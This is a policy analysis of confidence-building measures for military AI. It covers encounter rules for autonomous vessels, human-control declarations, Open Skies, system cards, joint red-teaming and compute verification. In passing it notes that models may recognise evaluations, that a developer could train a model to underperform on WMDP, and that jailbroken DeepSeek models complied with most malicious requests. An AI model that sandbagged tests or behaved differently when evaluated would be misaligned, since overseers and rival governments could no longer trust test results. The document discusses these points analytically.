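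The agreement could also provide for notice before a state sends autonomous systems into a disputed area, and for officers to consult afterwards. Its main attraction is that other countries can watch how a drone behaves even though they cannot inspect its code. There was also some Chinese interest. In February 2020, Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, cited the 1972 agreement in arguing for CBMs with the United States, including on military AI.

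CNAS presents several related measures as preliminary concepts for study, without advocating any of them. One is to mark vehicles with paint, lights or a radio broadcast to show how autonomous they are. Fighter pilots already tip their wings to show a rival the missiles underneath, but a painted marking would be less credible because a state can paint any marking it likes. "Level of autonomy" is also vague when one vehicle can switch between modes. A foreign officer could easily misjudge a vehicle from its marking, since even trained operators have misunderstood their own automation, as the crew of Air France Flight 447 did before the plane crashed into the Atlantic in 2009.

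States could instead keep autonomous systems out of certain areas, such as demilitarised zones, airliner routes or waters that two countries claim. A ban would be most useful in disputed waters, but it would also be hardest to negotiate there, because a government that withdraws its drones may appear to be weakening its claim. A ban is more realistic where both sides already accept that a dispute exists and have some arrangements for keeping their forces apart.

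Better testing would reduce accidents by making the systems themselves more reliable. Governments could publish how they test military AI without publishing the results, agree on common standards, or share civilian research on safety, much as American and Soviet crews cooperated in the Apollo–Soyuz mission of 1975. But a rival that learns to test its weapons properly will also have weapons that work better. Whether that is worse than facing unreliable ones depends on the weapon and on how likely a war is.

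For nuclear forces, the report considers a promise that people will make every launch decision and a ban on putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed bombers or submarines. Missiles, which do not come back, would be exempt. A state that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack might want an automatic means of retaliation, like the partly automated one the Soviet Union reportedly built. Without it, the state might be tempted to strike first or to fire on an uncertain warning. The ban would be easier to agree on than the promise because, as far as Horowitz and Scharre knew in 2021, no country had deployed a nuclear-armed uncrewed platform. Russia, however, was reportedly developing a nuclear-armed underwater drone.

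### A worked case: the vessel that lost its link

Suppose that an uncrewed patrol vessel belonging to state B loses its radio link in international waters. It continues on its programmed route at 20 knots towards a warship of state A, which is five nautical miles away and recovering a helicopter. The warship's captain has about fifteen minutes to respond. B's officers can tell A over a hotline that they have lost contact, but they cannot call the vessel back.

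The table shows how the 1972 duties and the newer proposals would apply to this case. It adds a rule on lost links, which such an agreement would probably need.

| Rule | What it would require of B | What A's crew could see |
|---|---|---|
| Keep clear | The vessel alters course and does not hinder the helicopter's landing | A breach, on radar |
| No simulated attacks | It does not aim weapons at the warship or make a mock attack run | Most breaches, though a straight course at speed may look like an attack |
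| Agreed signals | It broadcasts that it has lost its link | Whether the signal came, but not whether it was true |
| Advance notice | B announces the patrol area several days ahead | Whether the notice came and whether the vessel stayed in the area |
| Marking | The vessel shows that it is now acting without supervision | The marking, but not whether it is accurate |
| Off-limits areas | The route avoids the agreed zone | A breach, if both sides accept the same map |
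| Fire only if fired upon | The software never shoots first | A breach, but only once the vessel has fired |
| Lost link | The vessel stops or turns for home | Its movement, but not whether it had really lost the link |
| Testing | B has tested how the vessel behaves without a link | Nothing |

If the vessel turns away, A's captain learns that it followed the rule this time, but not what the software would have done if the warship had fired a warning shot. Repeated encounters help a little. After 100 similar and independent encounters without a breach, A could be 95% confident that the vessel breaks the rules in fewer than about 3% of such encounters. But B can install new software overnight, which would make the old record much less informative, and a record from peacetime patrols is a poor guide to how the vessel would behave in a crisis.

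The lost-link rule also creates a problem that the 1972 negotiators did not face. If B's vessels go home whenever they lose contact, A can clear them from an area by jamming their radios. B would then want either a ban on jamming or permission for its vessels to stay. With such permission in place, A would have trouble telling whether a vessel that stayed was using it or ignoring the rules.

An annual review could still be valuable. Where the Soviet admiral could promise to punish a pilot, B's navy would have to promise to correct the software. The correction would matter more than punishing one pilot, because every vessel running the software may have the same fault. A could not inspect the correction, but it could see whether B's other vessels stopped making the same mistake.

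### Statements about human control

Governments have so far agreed on principles rather than rules for encounters. In February 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than fifty states later endorsed it, but China did not. Signatories agree to test military AI throughout its life, to have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and to be able to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. The first version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the United States removed that passage before opening the declaration for endorsement that November. B could sign the declaration in good faith and still be unable to deactivate a vessel it could not reach.

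The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) address similar issues. Their latest text, *Pathways to Action* (REAIM, 2026), states that AI systems that assist decisions should "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement", and that the right degree of human involvement depends on the circumstances. It encourages voluntary CBMs, including exchanges of information on national policies and legal reviews "where consistent with national security", visits to facilities, and arrangements for communicating in a crisis. It provides no way to verify what states do, and the security exception lets each government decide what information to withhold.

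Support for these texts has declined. More than 60 countries endorsed the 2024 text. At the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the declaration, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later listed 45, including Britain, France, Pakistan and Ukraine. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that the declaration was the first REAIM outcome document that neither the United States nor China supported.

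China had also declined to support the 2024 text. Just Security attributes this mainly to the text's wording on human involvement in nuclear decisions. Yet two months after that summit, Xi and Biden jointly affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Beijing may have objected more to making the commitment in that forum than to the commitment itself.

The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen in November 2026 is broader and vaguer. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Scott Bessent, who first said the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", meaning AI. Later in the interview, he described an agreement that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Only the first version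 would clearly cover a patrol boat's decision to fire on a drone. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Xinhua reports that the two governments will draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", which might include an explanation.

The 2024 statement is narrow, but its phrase "control over the decision" is fairly demanding. "Involved" is weaker, since it covers an officer who approves a machine's recommendation after two seconds, and it also covers everyone aboard the *Vincennes*. None of these texts gives another state a way to find out whether an officer weighed a decision or merely approved it.

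### Would the rules hold?

Agreed rules did not prevent deadly fighting on the border between China and India in June 2020. India reported 20 dead, and China later acknowledged four. But the soldiers fought mainly with stones and clubs, which CNAS attributes partly to earlier agreements. One of these, from 1996, barred both sides from opening fire within two kilometres of the line between them. Fear of a larger war between two nuclear powers may have restrained them as much. The rule was at least clear, because everyone nearby can hear a gunshot, and when shots were fired that September, each government blamed the other. Soldiers under orders not to shoot could also use clubs instead. An armed drone may have no option between flying past and opening fire, so a similar rule for machines would have to specify what they should do instead of firing.

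Another objection is that a state that restrains itself is exposed if its rival cheats. CNAS thinks the risk may be greater for democracies, which are often more likely to comply with what they sign. The risk depends on how much a state gives up by following the rule and how much its rival gains by breaking it. A navy gives up little by keeping its patrol vessels half a kilometre from a rival's ships, and the rival gains little by coming closer. Similarly, a state that already keeps people in charge of nuclear launches loses almost nothing by promising to do so, even if another signatory is lying.

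Submarines in the First World War show where this reply fails. Prize law required them to surface before attacking a merchant ship, which exposed them to attack and took away the advantage of being underwater. The result was unrestricted submarine warfare. Small autonomous boats designed to swarm a warship before it can react would raise the same difficulty. A rule requiring them to keep their distance would remove most of their military value, and a government that accepted it in peacetime would have a strong reason to abandon it once it expected to fight.

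## Transparency and observation: from Open Skies to system cards and joint testing

A captain who watches an uncrewed vessel turn away learns how it behaved once, but not what else it can do or how well its owner tested it. The captain's government can find that out only if the rival lets outsiders examine the system. The main precedent is Open Skies, under which states let foreign aircraft photograph their territory.

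### Open Skies

At the Geneva summit of July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange military information and fly over each other's countries. He explained the idea to the Soviet leaders at the buffet that evening, and the US State Department's *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (1955) describes Nikita Khrushchev's reaction as "100 percent negative". Khrushchev said the flights would merely let each side's intelligence services confirm the fragments they already had. He had a point, because even on equal terms, a closed country gives up more by opening its skies than a country whose newspapers already publish much of the useful intelligence.

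The idea returned after the Cold War. The United States, Canada and 22 European states signed the Treaty on Open Skies in March 1992, and it came into force in 2002. Most of the text, in the Government of Canada's *Treaty On Open Skies* (2002), is about procedure:

- Each state has to accept a set number of flights a year and may not make more flights than it accepts. No state may use up more than half of another's quota. Spain has to accept four, for example, so the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, calculates that no single country can fly over it more than twice.
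- Visitors give at least 72 hours' notice of their arrival, then submit a flight plan at least 24 hours before the flight. The host may propose changes, for instance because of the weather, but cannot put any part of its territory off limits.
- Cameras may not distinguish objects less than 30 centimetres apart, and the limit for radar is three metres. The equipment has to be commercially available to all members, who may also take part in certifying it.
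- The host's monitors fly on the visitors' aircraft. Alternatively, the host can insist on providing the aircraft itself.
- The film stays on board until the flight is over, and the crew seals it with both sides present. Any member can then ask for a copy.

These rules mattered most to states without spy satellites. The Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance* notes that satellites can provide the same information in more detail, but not every member has them. A small state could ask an ally for satellite pictures, but it would have to trust that the ally hadn't altered them or left any out. Under the treaty it could choose the route, send its own officers and keep the film. When a visiting aircraft produces two original negatives, the host picks one and the visitor keeps the other, so if either side later shows a doctored picture, the other can produce the original.

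The treaty did not rule out concealment. A country could suspend a sensitive exercise within the 72 hours' notice, as the Congressional Research Service (2016), which advises the US Congress, points out, but hiding an armoured division is harder.

Treaty members had made 1,500 flights by early October 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2020). In 2014 Ukraine invited extra flights to monitor activity along its border with Russia. These flights gave other governments pictures that did not depend on either side's account, though they did not stop the fighting.

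By then members were already arguing about access. The treaty bars flights within ten kilometres of the border of any non-member state. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that Russia had used this rule since 2010 to refuse flights near Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two regions of Georgia that it recognises as independent. Another dispute began in 2014, when a Polish aircraft flew back and forth over Kaliningrad, a small Russian territory on the Baltic. According to the Wilson Quarterly (2021), Russia then limited flights there to 500 kilometres, citing the safety of civilian aircraft, and the United States responded by restricting Russian flights over Hawaii and the Aleutian Islands.

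The United States gave notice in May 2020 that it would leave the Open Skies Treaty, and left that November. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2021), Russia then insisted that the remaining members not share their images with Washington, while it expected to keep photographing American bases on their territory. The other members refused, and Russia left in December 2021. The other 32 members remain. The dispute was about who would end up with the evidence, a problem AI companies and governments also face when they disclose anything about a model.

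### System cards and published procedures

In the 2023 workshop report, Shoker and colleagues value system cards because a developer can describe a model's abilities without giving anyone access to the model or revealing enough to copy it. For defence systems, they would have the cards also cover how operators misuse or over-rely on the software. They mention the Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone, which a 2021 UN report described as a lethal autonomous weapon used in Libya. The description was controversial because outsiders could not tell how much the drone had done by itself. A system card might have narrowed the disagreement if people had believed it.

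A system card offers a rival some reassurance that the developer knows the model's faults. If the model later does something strange, the rival can check whether the developer had already described that kind of failure.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now routinely publish system cards for their main models, and some run to more than a hundred pages. Companies don't always publish the card when they release the model. In 2025, Google published the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after the model became available, and xAI published the card for Grok 4 after about six weeks.

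Two American states have turned part of this practice into law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model when they release it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires safety frameworks. Both laws require companies to report serious incidents to state officials, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. The frameworks resemble another of the workshop's suggestions, that developers and governments publish their procedures, such as who must approve a worrying capability, even if they keep system details secret.

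SB 53 also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, so a foreign government has slightly more reason to believe a Californian company's system card than a purely voluntary one. But companies may redact passages to protect trade secrets or national security, and a rival would most like to read those passages. Incident reports go to California's emergency office, not to the public. State law also cannot require the Pentagon or a foreign military to publish anything.

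The central weakness of a system card is that the developer chooses the tests, runs them and writes up the results. A government has reason to understate its model's abilities if it wants to avoid alarming a rival or keep a surprise in reserve, and to exaggerate them if it wants to deter an attack. So when a card shows a low score on hacking, a foreign reader cannot tell whether the model is weak, the testers were unskilled or someone withheld the real figure.

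The tested model may also differ from the one in use. Shoker and colleagues note that system cards often describe the base model before the further training that makes it safer, while the public can usually reach only the later version. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat the tests. In April 2025, for example, Meta submitted a version of its Llama 4 model tuned for conversation to LMArena, a site where users compare chatbots. That version ranked second, but the downloadable version later ranked far lower. Recent models also often recognise that they are being tested, which makes even an accurately reported result weaker evidence of how they will behave in use.

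Developers could partly solve this problem by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the tested model, a short code computed from the model's file that changes if the file does. Someone with a copy of the deployed model could then confirm that it was the one tested. But a rival government normally has no copy, because the model runs on the developer's own servers.

### Joint testing

Workshop participants proposed collaborative red teaming to address doubts about cards. Outsiders who help attack a model see the results as they appear, so the developer can't simply make them up. Shoker and colleagues add that red teaming a foundation model mostly means finding out what it can do, which takes little background in machine learning. Diplomats and military officers could therefore take part, and might learn about the risks.

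Their precedents were exercises among friendly countries. Locked Shields, a cyber exercise run by a NATO centre, drew more than 2,000 experts from 32 countries in 2022. For AI, they suggested an exercise hosted by UNIDIR, which rivals could attend more easily.

Competing companies have since tried joint testing. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's publicly released models, with some of the outer safeguards relaxed, and published the results. Neither company gave the other its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained network. Anthropic reported that two of OpenAI's general-purpose models were too willing to cooperate with simulated misuse. OpenAI reported that Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy.

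Governments test models too, mainly those made by companies in their own or allied countries. In late 2024, the American and British AI institutes jointly tested an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model before release, under voluntary agreements. The developers could be open because the testers had no wish to use the findings against them. But if a rival government's testers discovered a way around a model's safeguards, they might keep it secret and save it for later.

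If a developer has published a model's weights, as several Chinese companies do, a rival government can test the model without asking permission. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it had run on its own servers so that it did not have to rely on DeepSeek's word. It found that the most secure of them complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. But the US Commerce Secretary presented the report as proof of American dominance, which would not have encouraged Beijing to agree to joint testing.

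The US–China plan is more modest. The two countries would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times, but neither would have to hand over a model or a test result. Ten days after describing the plan, Scott Bessent called an American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that were being used in cyberattacks, AsiaOne reports. Despite such tension, the two countries could still exchange methods, but they probably could not jointly test an unreleased model.

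Exchanging testing methods would still have some use. If both governments tested for the same dangers in roughly the same way, each could understand the results the other chose to publish, though it would not know whether they were true.

### Table-top exercises

Players in a table-top exercise disclose how their side would react to a hypothetical crisis, including whom they would call and how long a decision would take. Shoker and colleagues think this could show each government how the other's emergency procedures work and where they are likely to fail. A rival might learn, for instance, that a day's silence after an incident is normal because three ministries have to approve a reply.

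These exercises reveal little about the technology, so they are among the lower-risk measures to try. But a delegation can easily put on a show by acting more calmly than its government would, and the retired officials who attend unofficial meetings may not know what the current leadership would do. The workshop report acknowledges that even a simulation can be hard to organise where trust is low.

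Recent practice has mostly been among partners. In 2024 CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, held two exercises on AI security incidents with technology companies and other agencies, and drew on them for an information-sharing guide published in January 2025. Such work helps people who already intend to cooperate. An exercise between Chinese and American duty officers would do more to build confidence, and they could use it to rehearse using the new incident channel.

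### Sharing datasets and evaluations

The workshop also proposed that developers share datasets for teaching models what to refuse, such as questions about making chemical or biological weapons. A small company that cannot afford its own experts could then train and check its model against the same examples as a large one. This would reassure a rival that the other side's companies are less likely to help a terrorist by accident.

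The proposal rests on the workshop's premise that companies can share safety research without giving away performance research. In an example from Shoker and colleagues, a model's ability to explain nuclear physics is a capability, while its refusal to explain how to build a bomb is a safeguard. The premise seems right for refusals, since a list of refused questions does not help anyone build a more capable model.

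Evaluations of dangerous abilities are harder to share safely. To find out whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, testers have to turn off its refusals, because otherwise they would measure only the safeguard. They then try to get the model's best performance, perhaps by giving it software tools or many attempts. If they share those techniques, a rival can use them to improve its own model at other tasks. The test questions would also reveal which steps experts consider difficult. Only the general procedure is fairly safe to share, such as the use of a control group without access to the model.

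In 2024 the Center for AI Safety and its partners published a partial solution to this problem. WMDP contains 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that test knowledge close to what a weapon-maker would need. The researchers removed the most sensitive questions before publication. Anyone, including a rival, can run the test. But a developer can train a model to do badly on it, and a good score on multiple-choice questions does not show that the model could guide someone through the laboratory work.

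Another legal obstacle is that American export rules restrict sharing some weapons-related information with foreigners, so many laboratories test only with material outside those rules. The workshop's participants therefore suggested starting with public information that is hard to find. They also proposed giving cooperative states access to shared data and testing facilities as an incentive, but doubted this would mean much to China or the United States, which have plenty of both.

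Existing exchanges are again mostly between friendly parties. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are large American developers, announced an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. These companies compete for customers, but they are under the same government and face many of the same attackers.

### Content provenance and watermarks

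Provenance tools help establish where a picture, recording or text came from, while the measures so far concern what a model can do. In March 2022 a fake video circulated in which the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, appeared to tell his soldiers to surrender. A forged order or threat between nuclear powers could do more damage, especially if officials had little time to check it.

One method attaches a signed record to the file. The C2PA standard, whose backers include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, can record which camera or AI model produced an image and what edits followed. The record is cryptographically bound to the file, so later changes are detectable. Another method, watermarking, hides a pattern in the content itself. For example, a language model can favour certain unlikely word sequences, which a detector then looks for.

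Paraphrasing a text can remove its watermark, and for some images, saving the file in a compressed format is enough. Shoker and colleagues also warn that a forger can add a watermark to an authentic recording to make it look fake. In a crisis, that might be worse than removing one, because a government could dismiss a real warning. A missing watermark is also weak evidence that content is authentic, because many developers never add one.

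China has required visible and embedded labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, so on this point the two rivals want something similar from their own companies. Labels for the public do little to reassure another government, however, because a state that runs a covert influence campaign will not label it, and states often like tools that are hard to trace. The workshop's narrower suggestion, that a government unilaterally commit to using provenance tools for its own diplomatic messages, is more promising. A rival would then have grounds to doubt an unsigned video of that government's leader, as long as the signing keys stayed secure.

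### How this differs from inspection

Open Skies gave the observer some control over the evidence, while most of the AI measures leave it with the developer. The table compares a published system card and a joint test with an inspection of a laboratory or data centre.

| Measure | Who controls the evidence | What the host can hide | Which secrets it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | The developer | Bad results, other versions, unreleased models | Only what the developer chooses to publish |
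| Joint test | The host supplies the model, and visitors choose some of the tests | Other versions, or abilities it has trained the model not to show | Some abilities and weaknesses, and the visitors' test methods |
| On-site inspection | The inspectors, within the access agreed | Undeclared sites, and work moved before the visit | Hardware, security arrangements and perhaps code or weights |

A joint test could borrow from Open Skies. The two sides could agree to limit the number of questions, as the treaty limited the cameras, and each could keep a full record of the answers. Visitors could choose half the questions on the day. Deception would still be easier than under aerial observation, because the host could load a different model in a few minutes but couldn't build a false landscape with three days' notice.

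### Where observation becomes verification

Observation becomes verification when the observer is checking a commitment and can obtain evidence that the other side does not control. Under Open Skies, a photograph of a tank depot could reassure a neighbour or show that an army had exceeded a limit. The treaty's members recorded in its preamble that the flights might help monitor compliance with arms control agreements.

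The closest AI equivalent would be monitoring hardware, because chips are easier to count than copies of software. If two governments merely told each other where their largest data centres were and invited visits, that would be a confidence-building measure. But if they agreed to limit the computing power anyone could use to train a single model, inspectors would need to know what the chips had been used for.

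In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check what AI developers declare about their training runs. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they were training, and the developer would keep records of each run. Inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips and repeat small parts of the training to check that the snapshots matched the declared runs. If 2% of the chips in a large data centre had taken part in a secret run, a sample of 150 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. This works only if the inspectors have a complete list of chips, so Shavit also proposed that governments track chips from the factory.

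Such a check could establish how much computing went into a model, but not what the model can do. Shoker and colleagues point out that better algorithms and further training of existing models make hardware controls insufficient to prevent misuse. The records would also contain some of the developer's most valuable secrets. To protect them, the comparison could run on a sealed computer that reports only whether the records match. Both governments would have to trust that computer, and each would probably want to help certify it, as Open Skies members did with their cameras.
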